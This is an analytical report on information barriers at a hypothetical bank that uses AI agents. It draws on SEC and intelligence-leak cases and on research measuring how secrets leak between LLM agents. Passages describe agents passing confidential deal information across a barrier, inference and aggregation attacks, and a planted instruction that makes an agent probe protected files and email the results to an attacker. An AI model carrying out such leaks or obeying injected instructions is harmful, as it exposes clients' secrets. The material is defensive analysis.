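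Information about completed trades is worth protecting because a large investor may take days to build a position. A proprietary trader who saw that the investor had been buying all day could guess that it would buy again the next day, and buy first.

The SEC did not allege that any trader had done this. Virtu Financial, the parent company, replied that the lawsuit was about hypothetical access and alleged no actual misuse. That defence is hard to test because a shared account's log shows that someone opened a record but doesn't identify them. According to *Virtu, a large market maker, to pay $2.5 million SEC fine*, the company also said that it had itself reported the problem to the SEC in 2019, and that the problem coincided with moving a newly acquired business into a back-office database. A barrier could plausibly fail this way, since back-office staff need trades from every part of a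 firm, and their systems end up giving access to both sides of the barrier without anyone deciding that they should.

The SEC accused the broker-dealer of violating Section 15(g), which requires reasonable policies against the misuse of inside information. It also accused both companies of misleading customers, some of whom had asked how Virtu protected their data and were told that only employees who needed it could see it. These fraud claims, which required the SEC to prove only negligence, survived a motion to dismiss in August 2024, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025).

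The SEC still dropped the fraud claims in a settlement that a federal court approved on 2 December 2025 (SEC, *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC*, 2025). Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations, accepted a permanent injunction against violating Section 15(g), and agreed to pay $2.5 million. The SEC gave up all its other claims against Virtu Americas and every claim against the parent, and cannot bring them again.

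So no court decided whether the shared passwords broke the law. Lawyers for both sides had agreed at the 2024 hearing that no earlier cases about Section 15(g) were on point. A bank that gives several agents one service account therefore has little case law to guide it, but the SEC was willing to sue over access alone.

### The technician at Otis

Jack Teixeira maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. His work gave him an account on JWICS, a top-secret network, which let him read the intelligence stored there. The FBI believes he began posting classified material to a chat group on Discord around February 2022, first as text he had rewritten and later as photographs of documents. FBI agents arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

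The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) found that people in the leaker's unit had confused access with permission. Some believed that anyone with the right clearance and a JWICS account could read whatever they found there. Technicians needed access to the system to maintain it, but they didn't need to read its contents. The unit blurred this distinction by encouraging technicians to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings gave them more secret information than they needed and made it awkward to ask why a technician was reading intelligence.

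Colleagues still noticed, four times:

- In July or August 2022 someone saw Teixeira viewing intelligence and told his supervisor, but nobody recorded it in writing.
- In September a colleague saw him copying something onto a sticky note. He received an order to shred it, and nobody checked what it said or whether he obeyed.
- In October he asked very detailed questions at a briefing and tried to answer others, and leaders present questioned how highly classified the information he was citing was.
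- In January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again, after two orders to stop.

The squadron went to security officials only after the fourth incident, and it gave them a much milder account and left out the written memos. The Inspector General concluded that three people had deliberately withheld information they knew they had to report. Some members of the unit had feared that security officials might "overreact". According to the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera's Unit*, the Air Force disciplined 15 people, and investigators found no evidence that Teixeira's supervisors knew he was leaking.

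The Inspector General thought proper reporting might have shortened the leak by several months. It could hardly have prevented the leak, because by the FBI's dating the leaker had been posting for about five months before anyone noticed what he was reading. On quiet nights his crew of three were the only people in the facility, and they sometimes worked alone for hours. No controls monitored what they printed, so the unit was relying on colleagues to speak up about someone they worked with.

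An agent's activity is much easier to record than Teixeira's was, but his supervisors also had records, in memos that they kept within the squadron. If alerts about the coordinating agent go only to the team that depends on it, that team will have similar reasons to play them down, so the alerts should go straight to the control room.

### From the advisory agent to the trading agent

The example bank's coordinating agent is in a more powerful position than either a compliance officer or a technician, because it reads reports from both sides and also tells both sides what to do. Suppose the takeover target is a company called Harwick. The plan could then reach the trading agent in four steps:

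| Step | What the agent writes | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory agent reports to the coordinating agent | "Harwick valuation finished. Client wants to announce by the 30th." | The target, the deal and the date |
| Coordinating agent saves a plan to shared memory | "Harwick: busy period in last week of month." | The target and the date |
| Coordinating agent instructs the trading agent | "Keep capacity free for heavy Harwick volume from the 26th." | That something is about to happen to Harwick |
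| Trading agent logs its reasons for an order | "Bought Harwick ahead of expected volume." | The same, for anyone who can read the log |

Each message has a sensible purpose. Only the third crosses the barrier, and it contains no client name, price or document. If the coordinating agent had not sent it, the trading agent might still have found the second message in the shared memory.

Telling the coordinating agent to be more discreet solves only part of the problem, because any instruction to the trading agent that is better for its having read the plan also carries some information about the plan. Its instructions would leak nothing if they were the same whether or not the plan existed, but then reading the plan would not have improved them.

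The bank can avoid this by using one system to read material from both sides and another to instruct them. A monitoring agent could safely read both sides if it could report only to the control room, and a scheduling agent could instruct both sides if it could not read client material. A single coordinating agent would ordinarily do both jobs, which would defeat the barrier.

### How a network's shape changes who finds out

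In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) measured how often a secret reaches the wrong agent during ordinary teamwork. They used 485 simulated tasks from corporate, financial, medical and legal settings, each involving a protected fact and a policy on who could have it. They ran every task in six networks, using the model Qwen3-32B. The smallest network had two agents, and the larger ones added agents with no right to the fact.

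The researchers watched seven routes: the final answer, messages between agents, what agents sent to tools, what the tools returned, shared memory, logs and finished files. These are the results with no attacker present:

| Network | Tasks in which an added agent received the fact |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% (no added agents) |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four equal agents | 45.6% |
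| Seven equal agents | 44.1% |
| Ten equal agents | 44.7% |
| One head, two sub-coordinators, four workers | 49.9% |

The main finding is the size of the increase, since the zero is true by definition and some increase was likely once the researchers added agents who weren't supposed to know. The number of agents mattered surprisingly little, as four equal agents leaked about as often as ten. With seven agents, adding a layer of management led to more leakage than having one coordinator.

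In all six networks, about 61% to 63% of tasks had at least one leak. A bank that counted leaks without checking who received them would have thought the networks equally safe. Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the fact reached some unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of tasks. By their own definitions, this share should not exceed the share with any leak, so the totals are less trustworthy than the comparison between networks.

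The choice of model mattered at least as much as the network's shape. Across the five larger networks, the fact reached an added agent in 57% to 66% of tasks with GPT-5-mini, 21% to 24% with Llama-3.3-70B, and 9% to 12% with Gemini-3.7-Flash. The layered network was the worst only for Qwen3-32B, so a bank can't assume that a shape that looks safe in the table will be safe with another model.

Even Gemini, with its low average, has a weakness that would matter to the bank. In the layered network it passed on account numbers, dates of birth and similar identifiers at most 3.7% of the time, but it passed on confidential strategy, which would include a takeover plan, 27.6% of the time.

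Agents were also far more likely to disclose the fact when someone asked them to confirm something, doing so in 25.9% of those turns compared with under 3% of every other kind. A coordinating agent that checks its understanding before assigning work will often ask for confirmation.

### Shared memory, search indexes and vaults

The same study, by Ogundoyin and Ikram, offers some of the best evidence about shared memory because it compared two software frameworks running the same model. In LangGraph, agents work from a shared state that keeps earlier information available. In AutoGen, they pass messages to each other. In runs of the layered network where every added agent was at least two steps from the agent that first opened the fact, the fact still reached one of the added agents in 60.3% of LangGraph runs and 2.8% of AutoGen runs.

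AutoGen's agents probably lost the details as they retold the story, while LangGraph's shared state preserved them. The researchers caution that the frameworks also differ in other ways, including scheduling. AutoGen is not safe in general, though. It had the highest leakage rate of the eight frameworks they compared across all seven routes, at 43.4%, while four others were below 0.7%.

Like shared memory, a search index holds passages from many files in one place. The software that builds the index must be able to read all of those files, so it is above the wall even if the index later gives each agent only the results that agent is allowed to see. Audit logs have the same problem. The log that Pereyra wants law firms to keep, with every retrieval and context window, would contain every client's secrets, so a firm would need to guard it more closely than any single client's file.

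People can create a shared store without meaning to. iManage's *Are Your Information Barriers AI-Ready?* describes AI tools that let lawyers upload documents to a vault and share it with colleagues. The documents may be behind an ethical wall in the firm's main system, but the vault has its own member list. If a lawyer adds a colleague who is outside the wall, that colleague can read everything in the vault. iManage sells software for managing such walls and names no firm where this has happened. Still, the flaw is easy to understand, because the wall restricts access to the original file but not to the uploaded copy.

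iManage adds that most agents inherit the access of whoever triggers them, and that this breaks down when an agent runs by itself. An agent that starts whenever someone tags a document, for example, may have no obvious person whose limits it should follow. The temptation is to give it an account that can open anything it might encounter, which puts it above every wall in the firm.

### Hijacked tools, administrators and vendors

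A system with wide access is also an attractive target for theft. In October 2026, attackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with the help of one of its internal AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea has denied it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers spent five months preparing. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned what he did and whom he worked with. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a job, and put him through several rounds of interviews with a fake company. The coding test he downloaded contained malware.

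On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and the AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers from Binance's wallets. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the AI tool was the only new element of the attack. The attackers needed no AI for the poisoned software, the fake recruiter or the reuse of credentials, and he also blamed an overly broad permission to deploy code. It isn't clear how much the AI tool could access by itself, so the theft is weak evidence about any particular design. But an assistant that serves many engineers presumably needs access to their work. An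 attacker who controls the example bank's coordinating agent would have a similar advantage, and wouldn't need to compromise the advisory and trading agents separately.

Human administrators are also above the wall. Whoever maintains the coordinating agent can usually read its memory and change its instructions, so that person has both the kind of access Teixeira had and some control over trading. If the administrator uses a shared account, the bank also has the same problem Virtu had.

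The company that supplies the model may be above the wall too. If the advisory and trading agents both send their context windows to one vendor, that vendor's servers process information from both sides of the barrier, and perhaps the secrets of a rival bank. A contract can forbid the vendor to keep the text or train on it, but the bank will find it hard to check compliance. The bank could remove the vendor by running a model on its own computers, but it would have to buy hardware and perhaps accept a weaker model. Its own administrators would also be able to see into one more system.

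### What the remedies cost

The bank could stop the coordinating agent from reading what it passes on. The advisory agent would put its valuation in a sealed container, such as the variables in Microsoft's toolkit, and the coordinating agent would see only a job number, a deadline and a fixed status such as "finished". Separate software would decide who may open the container. This would have prevented the Harwick message, provided the job number didn't identify the company.

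The bank would lose most of the benefit of the coordinating agent's intelligence. The agent could not notice that a valuation contradicts a loan file, or that two clients want incompatible things. In tests by Li and colleagues, groups of agents chose correctly far less often than one agent with all the facts, which suggests that the loss could be large. Someone in the control room would have to resolve the conflicts, and the bank might then find that ordinary scheduling software could do the rest of the job.

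A less drastic option is to let the agent read but filter what it sends. Ogundoyin and Ikram built such a filter, RECONS, which looks for protected facts in a message, checks whether the recipient may have them, and disguises or removes those it may not. They compared it with Presidio, an open-source tool for removing personal data, and with blanket redaction, which removes every protected fact it detects regardless of the recipient:

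| Filter | Forbidden disclosures that got through | Permitted disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.3% | 94.1% |

Without a filter, 96.7% of the forbidden disclosures got through. Checking the recipient preserved far more useful information than blanket redaction and gave almost the same protection. However, the 94.1% figure is based on little evidence, since only 303 of the 34,884 disclosures tested were permitted, and they came from 10 of the 405 tasks.

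The filter's bigger problem is failing to recognise sensitive facts, which caused about 95% of the leaks that remained. It missed or failed to remove 55.7% of the facts whose sensitivity depended on meaning, such as legal strategies and internal assessments. It would probably catch a client's account number but might well miss a phrase like "heavy Harwick volume".

Ogundoyin and Ikram also tried a stricter rule, which blocked a fact if its recipient had any route to an agent that shouldn't have that fact. In a small test the rule blocked 14 of 17 permitted disclosures, and they left it out. At the example bank, it would stop the advisory agent from reporting anything confidential to the coordinating agent, because the coordinating agent can always write to the trading agent.

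Separate memory for each client matter is easier to recommend. It keeps the trading agent from finding the saved plan, and it limits what an attacker gains by taking over one agent. However, the bank has to store and process some material repeatedly, and it loses lessons that could have helped the next client. It also needs a separate index for each matter, or one index that reliably filters every search. Because the bank can't use these memories to discover that two clients' interests conflict, it still needs a conflict database run by a few people above the wall.

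The trading agent could instead ask a checker a yes-or-no question before each order, much as Wu and Gong's sidecars do. But a refusal, like an entry on a restricted list, is a tip if it occurs only when the bank has a secret. The bank could also refuse orders for companies about which it knows nothing. If it has confidential deals involving r companies and adds d others, the chance that a refused company is involved in a deal is:

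r / (r + d)

With 5 real deals and 45 added companies on the list, only one refusal in ten would point to a deal. However, the bank would have to give up trading in those 45 companies solely to disguise the deals. The bank must also answer only about genuine orders, or an agent could ask about every publicly listed company and collect the whole list in an afternoon.

The bank can put different administrators in charge of the files and the keys that decrypt them. One team would store and back up the encrypted files, and another would manage the keys without access to the storage. Neither team could read a client's file alone, so a technician in Teixeira's position could keep the storage running without being able to open the reports in it.

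This arrangement needs more staff and makes faults slower to repair. A technician can't open a file to check whether it survived a crash, and losing a key can make the file permanently unreadable. Emergencies at night would require someone from each team, which is expensive for an organisation with three people on its night shift. Encryption also can't protect the file while an ordinary AI agent is using it, because the model has to receive the text in readable form. Whoever controls the machine running the model, whether an administrator at the bank or an engineer at the vendor, may be able to read the text without the keys.

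## Whether access rules can stop inference

Suppose the example bank controlled the people and systems above the wall so that no message from the advisory side reached the trading agent. The agent might still work out the takeover plan from records that all staff may read. The shared calendar shows that the bankers who cover Harwick's industry have cancelled their holidays, and the travel system shows two trips to the town where Harwick has its head office. Neither record mentions a deal, and the bank could justify leaving each one open.

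Access rules usually determine whether a reader may open each item, but not whether that reader may know what the items show together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that applying least privilege to each tool leaves the same gap.

### Compiled secrets and the analyst's mosaic

Governments faced this problem long before it arose in computer systems. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that warrants secrecy and that no single item shows. For example, a naval base's fuel orders, food deliveries and leave rosters may each be unclassified, even though a table combining them reveals when a ship will sail.

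Agencies also use this reasoning to withhold harmless documents from the public, on the theory that a foreign analyst might fit them into a mosaic. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2005 article by the legal scholar David Pozen for the idea. Pozen thought the theory was basically sound but objected that agencies applied it in ways nobody could disprove.

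Users can infer restricted data from a database using only arithmetic. Suppose a payroll system hides individual salaries but gives the total for any group of ten or more. A manager asks for the total for a department of twelve, then for the eleven who joined before June. The difference is the newcomer's salary, even though both groups met the minimum size. In the late 1970s, Dorothy Denning and others showed that minimum group sizes generally fail to stop such "tracker" attacks.

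Securities law treats the same skill as legitimate, and investment firms pay well for it. In *Elkind v. Liggett & Myers* (1980), a US appeal court recognised that a skilled analyst may combine public information with seemingly trivial details from a company to work out something material that the public doesn't know. When the SEC restricted selective disclosure in 2000, it said that a company could still give an analyst an immaterial detail, even if it happened to complete the analyst's picture.

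The doctrine doesn't protect someone who had a real tip. Raj Rajaratnam, who ran the hedge fund Galleon, argued at his 2011 trial that his trades were based on a mosaic of research. Prosecutors played recordings of his conversations with insiders, and the jury convicted him on all 14 counts.

Classification depends on what the result reveals, so a clerk who deduces a sailing date from supply orders may have created a secret document. An analyst who deduces a takeover from company filings may have done nothing wrong, because insider-dealing law depends mostly on where the information came from. The example bank has to satisfy both tests. Its trading agent may act on a conclusion drawn from public filings, but if it reached the same conclusion from the bankers' travel records, a regulator would probably regard those records as an indirect route from the client's plan to the trade.

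### Two coin tosses

The smallest example of the problem needs two fair coin tosses, A and B, each recorded as 0 or 1. The secret S is their exclusive-or, which is 0 if the tosses match and 1 if they differ:

| A | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who learns only that A is 0 still has no idea about S, since B is as likely to be 0 as 1. The same goes for someone who learns only B. Someone who learns both knows S for certain. In terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another:

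I(S; A) = 0 bits

I(S; B) = 0 bits

I(S; A, B) = 1 bit

S contains only one bit of information. A reviewer who scored each item for sensitivity without error would give both tosses a score of zero and release them. A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because no score is lower than zero.

Real fragments usually reveal something on their own. In an example from *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), one agent holds the digits 12, another holds 34, and a third joins them into the access code 1234. Each half cuts the possible codes from 10,000 to 100, and a careful reviewer might notice that. The bank's calendar and travel records lie somewhere between this example and the previous one.

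### What a limit on each agent guarantees

If fragments can combine like this, it matters whether an organisation can cap the leakage from each agent and add up the caps. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied agents working in a line. Agent i has a private secret Sᵢ, receives a message from the agent before it, and passes on an output Oᵢ. If each agent's output reveals at most εᵢ bits about its own secret, and the secrets are independent of one another, then the final output is subject to this limit:

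I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1)ε₁ + 2^(N−2)ε₂ + … + ε_N

If each of four agents leaks at most 0.1 bits, the total leakage can't exceed 1.5 bits. Asif and Amiri interpret the powers of two in the bound as amplification, in which a leak by an early agent grows at each handover.

But the formula is only an upper limit, and a looser one than their assumptions allow. The last agent's output can reveal at most ε_N about its own secret. Whatever it reveals about earlier secrets must have come through the message it received, so:

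I(O_N; S₁, …, S_N) ≤ ε_N + I(O_(N−1); S₁, …, S_(N−1))

Repeating this step back to the first agent gives ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N, or 0.4 bits in the example. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think leakage doubles at each step.

The assumption about messages is a bigger worry for a bank than the doubling. Suppose the first agent scrambles its secret bit by combining it with a random bit, as in the coin example, and sends the result. The second agent has the same random bit among its ordinary files and uses it to unscramble the message. Neither agent's output reveals anything about that agent's own secret, so both have a leakage of zero, yet the final output reveals the first agent's secret in full. Agents that share a search index or a memory may have inputs in common like this, in which case the caps don't guarantee any limit on the total leakage. The theorem also applies only to an observer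 who sees just the last output, whereas a coordinating agent sees many.

Asif and Amiri trained small models with a penalty for revealing private context. On medical questions with LLaMA-7B, the penalty cut estimated leakage per agent from 0.49 to 0.06 in a line of two agents and from 1.05 to 0.14 in a line of five. The share of harmless questions answered correctly fell by six percentage points in both cases. The penalty looks useful, but the rise from 0.49 to 1.05 between the two lines without it doesn't confirm the theorem, because those figures are averages per agent and the theorem concerns the total at the end of the line.

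### Splitting a secret across several agents

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested whether agents notice when their separate answers add up to a secret. They built 119 scenarios in which each agent holds one harmless table. In one scenario, the first table matches customer numbers to names, the second lists purchases, and the third holds insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three agents can discover that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart. Other questions also require answers from several agents but reveal nothing sensitive, and the agents should answer those.

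The researchers compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two defences. In the "theory of mind" defence, each agent estimates what the questioner already knows and might be trying to learn. In the consensus defence, the agents pool their records of past questions and answers and vote on each new question. A single vote to refuse blocks the question.

| Defending model | Method | Harmful combinations blocked | Legitimate questions answered |
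|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary reasoning | 31.1% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | Theory of mind | 88.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | Consensus | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary reasoning | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Theory of mind | 96.6% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Consensus | 89.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | Ordinary reasoning | 70.5% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5 | Theory of mind | 94.2% | 61.6% |
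| GPT-5 | Consensus | 88.0% | 66.3% |

With ordinary reasoning, Qwen and Gemini showed no sign of distinguishing harmful combinations from legitimate questions. Qwen failed to block 68.9% of the harmful combinations and answered exactly the same share of the legitimate questions. Theory of mind made the agents treat everyone as suspect, which lowered Gemini's score on legitimate questions by 13 points. The consensus defence blocked slightly less in most cases and did not reduce legitimate answers. Even in the best configuration, the agents handled both halves of a matched pair correctly only 61.8% of the time.

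Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for which agents to question and what to ask, which a real attacker might lack. They did this to measure the flow of information separately from the attacker's cleverness. The leakage figures are therefore close to an upper bound for the attacker model, which was always Qwen3-32B. A stronger model might carry out the same plan better.

### Newer models

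Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with this year's models, but two related tests have used newer models than the original did. Qiao and colleagues, whose paper now covers models as recent as GPT-5.4, ran a test with no attacker. In their example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for a manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". It then tells the manager that the user may be looking for a job.

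The study used 1,000 cases in which no single tool's reply reveals the sensitive conclusion, but two to five replies together do. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and revealed the conclusion in 88.6%. GPT-5.4 revealed it least often, at 86.4%. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two replies to 93.4% when it depended on five, so spreading the information across more replies did not protect it.

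The test was too severe for the percentages to estimate how often this happens in an office. Every reply the agent needed for its task also contained one of the clues, and nobody told the models which conclusion to avoid. The failure of the remedies is more informative. With reasoning switched on, the best of three privacy instructions still left leakage at 69.8%. Training Qwen3-32B on similar cases reduced its leakage only from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set.

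Newer models are much better at keeping quiet about a secret they can recognise, but their readers can often guess it. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, gave assistants an invented user's memories, including records pointing to one sensitive fact such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message about a hotel, a flight or a dinner. A second model read the reply and made up to three guesses about the writer. The researchers subtracted the rate of correct guesses when the sensitive records were absent. These are the results when the assistant had instructions not to overshare:

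| Model | Secret stated outright | Secret inferred by the reader | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% | 96.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% | 94.8% |

(A case counts as a leak if any of five replies gave the secret away.)

The clues were mostly requests that the assistant made without being asked, such as asking the hotel for a small fridge for medication. Huang, Fu and colleagues counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records, so it could have left these details out. They also deleted the name of the condition from the user's records but kept the list of supplies. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the reader's first guess was then right 20.6% of the time, compared with 21.0% before. A bank that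 replaces "Harwick" with "Project Oak" in its files should expect a similar result if the files still describe Harwick's factories.

### When a refusal gives the secret away

An access rule can reveal what it protects. Suppose the bank's client is Corran, a listed company five times Harwick's size, and the bank's software blocks trading in both companies when the deal begins.

| Day | Trading agent's order | Answer |
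|---|---|---|
| Monday | Buy Corran | Accepted |
| Monday | Buy Harwick | Accepted |
| Tuesday | Buy Corran | Refused |
| Tuesday | Buy Harwick | Refused |

The trading agent has seen no document about the deal. But Corran and Harwick, two companies in the same industry, became unavailable for trading overnight, which suggests a deal between them, and Corran's size suggests that it is the buyer. The agent then reports to the coordinating agent, "Corran and Harwick unavailable since Tuesday, moving the money elsewhere in the sector," and anyone who reads that message can draw the same conclusion.

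Padding the restricted list with unrelated companies makes a single refusal ambiguous, but it doesn't help here if those companies have been on the list for weeks, because the two new entries stand out. The bank would need to add decoys on the same day and in believable pairs, so it would have to give up trading in twice as many companies for the same protection.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an attacker could learn from a refused request. The attacker plants an instruction for an agent to open a protected file. The system responds with "permission denied" instead of "file not found", which shows that the file exists, and the agent emails that fact to the attacker. By testing many files this way, the attacker could map everything the system protects. Ordinary flow labels miss the leak because a refused request returns no data to label.

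Chinaei's remedy records each refusal as an event and treats the agent's next action as possibly influenced by it. It blocked all three attacks he tried, while simple label tracking missed all three. These trials demonstrate the method but don't measure how often it would work, and it will sometimes flag innocent actions that follow a refusal. At the example bank, if the refusal of the Harwick order carried the takeover plan's label, the trading agent would become restricted merely by trying to buy the shares, much as if the bank had brought it over the wall.

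The wording of a refusal can reveal more than the refusal itself. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) reports on 895 attempts to extract a protected value that was already in a model's context. The value appeared in 52 of the final answers, 27 of which were refusals that quoted it. Fixed wording written by a programmer would prevent this mistake. The bank could use one generic message for restricted shares, credit limits and market halts, though an agent that compares Monday's response with Tuesday's would still notice the change.

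Telling an agent to avoid mentioning a secret can also leave clues to it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models told to hide a secret word while writing about something else mostly chose topics conspicuously far from it. A guesser choosing between candidates did worse than chance with every model except DeepSeek's, so anyone who knew to reverse the guesses would do well. Hiding the word did work against a guesser with no candidates, who named it in 2 of 210 cases, compared with 45 before the models were told to hide it. That result is less reassuring for takeover targets, because a trader looking for them usually has a shortlist.

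### Sharing a history of questions

The payroll manager's two questions look suspicious only when seen together, so one remedy is to keep a record of what people have already asked. Results from Patil and colleagues suggest that this record helps only a defending agent that can reason about it. They gave each agent a list of sensitive combinations and then added a record of past questions. The record raised GPT-5's blocking rate from 75.9% to 92.1%, but Gemini's rose only from 33.7% to 39.1%, and Qwen's fell from 35.8% to 29.8%.

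Pooling the records worked better for the weaker models, partly because any one agent could block an answer. When Qwen voted several times by itself under the same rule, it blocked even more, 97.1%, but answered only 57.4% of legitimate questions. The pooled records seem to have helped the agents recognise when a question was safe.

But a pooled history contains each agent's answers, so every defender receives the fragments the attacker is trying to collect. That may be acceptable in a hospital. At the example bank, it would give the trading agent whatever the advisory agent had told other people. The bank would have to keep the history in a separate checker that neither agent can read, and that checker would be above the wall.

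### Limiting the total

Another approach is to cap how much anyone may learn about one subject. *PlanTwin* (2026), a design for agents that send part of their work to a cloud model, gives each field of a record a cost. The running total for an object o is:

B(o) = Δ₁(o) + Δ₂(o) + … + Δ_T(o)

Here Δₜ is the amount that newly disclosed information adds to the total at step t. The software blocks any disclosure that would push the total over the object's limit.

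Suppose the bank measures each disclosure in bits and sets a limit of 10, and there are 4,096 listed companies. Revealing the target's industry leaves 128 candidates and uses 5 bits. Revealing its size leaves 8 and uses another 4. Revealing the city of its head office would identify the target and use 3 more, so the limit blocks that disclosure. A trader could still buy a few shares in each of the eight remaining candidates.

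*PlanTwin* presents the rule as a practical limit, not a full guarantee, and the coin tosses show why. Each toss would get a disclosure score of zero, so the system would release both. The scores also depend on what the reader already knows, which the bank can only guess.

Differential privacy adds noise to statistics to guarantee that the answers barely change if one person's record is added or removed. The privacy losses from several answers can be added together, but Lahjouji and Colaco say that accounting for them across an agent's whole session remains an open problem. The method also suits a hospital with thousands of patients better than a bank with one takeover, because the takeover plan is a single record, and noise strong enough to hide it would also hide it from the people working on it.

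### Labels and fresh contexts

Of the mechanisms Lahjouji and Colaco surveyed, only information-flow control covered both secrets assembled from several answers and inferences drawn across sessions. But its labels are much weaker when the source records are unrestricted. If the calendar and the travel records are both open to all staff, a report that combines them is too, unless someone tells the system that this combination is sensitive. With 20 kinds of record there are 190 possible pairs and more than a million combinations of two or more, so nobody will review them all. The bank could restrict the few it can foresee. *Deny Without Disabling* takes this approach with the access code, attaching the rule to the use of the joined code rather than to its halves.

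*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) calls the general problem unsolved and recommends partial measures, such as recording which sources contributed to a result and defining which may be combined. It cites a monitor called PCAS, which tracks such dependencies and raised compliance with written policies from 48% to 93%. The improvement applies only to policies that someone had thought to write.

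Starting each task with an empty context prevents one agent from accumulating fragments of information. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that when agents consulted their memory of earlier sessions, their answers improved and the record revealed more about the user, and both effects grew with each session. Even an idealised filter on what users said could not reduce the leakage without losing the better answers. A bank that resets its agents between tasks loses them too.

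The reset must also come before the agent reads the secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a number in a model's context subtly changes its answers to unrelated requests. The researchers used only such answers to recover two-digit secrets almost perfectly and four-digit secrets exactly in 82% of cases, across eight commercial models. More capable models leaked more. An attacker must be able to query the agent, because the attack adapts its requests to the answers. The trading agent could do that if the bank let it ask the advisory agent about routine matters.

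Resetting the advisory agent, however often, doesn't stop a recipient from keeping notes. The trading agent could save one harmless fact each day and combine them on Friday. Withholding records that a task doesn't need is probably the most dependable measure. The trading agent doesn't need the bankers' calendar, for example, and most of the leaks in *InferPriv* came from records irrelevant to the request.

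### Conclusions from public sources

No internal barrier can stop an inference that outsiders could also make. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from unclassified material and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed a similar account by someone else.

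Investors routinely infer confidential plans from information they are allowed to see. In April 2019, while the oil company Occidental was trying to buy a rival, the research firm Gordon Haskett told clients that an Occidental jet had been in Omaha, where Warren Buffett works. Within days, Buffett's company announced that it would put $10 billion into the bid.

Agents make this kind of inference cheap enough to apply to everybody. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) describes an agent identifying the owner of an anonymous account. One post shows a conference's acceptance email for the owner's first paper, with the name hidden. Another mentions food near campus, and the platform displays the region. The agent combines these clues with the conference's public list of papers and authors to find the owner's name. Because anyone can read these sources, there is no access permission to revoke.

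At the example bank, the trading agent might correctly guess the Harwick takeover from aircraft movements and a new loan in Corran's accounts. The law generally allows it to trade on that guess. The bank would confirm the guess by refusing the order, but if it allows the order, it can prove the trade innocent only if it recorded everything the agent had read before the trade and can show that none of it came from the advisory side.

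## Whether a second approver is an independent check

The example bank's payments agent can't send money until a second party approves the transfer. This four-eyes rule depends on the second party catching some of the agent's mistakes. If both would make the same mistakes, the second review adds little.

### What a second reviewer is worth

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction p of bad payments, and r is the correlation between their misses. The fraction that gets past both is:

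p² + r·p(1−p)

The p² term is what the bank would get if the reviewers erred independently. The rest is the correlation multiplied by p(1−p), the variance of one reviewer's misses, and it measures the cost of having two people who fail on the same payments. With p at 10%:

| Correlation r | Bad payments that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 10.0% |

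An independent second reviewer stops nine-tenths of the bad payments that the first lets through. If the two reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.6, the second stops only about a third of those payments. Even a correlation of 0.1, which a manager would probably never notice, nearly doubles the number that both miss.

The formula treats p as fixed, so it may overstate the benefit of a second approver. Someone who knows that a colleague will also check a payment may check it less carefully, so adding an approver can raise p.

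### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

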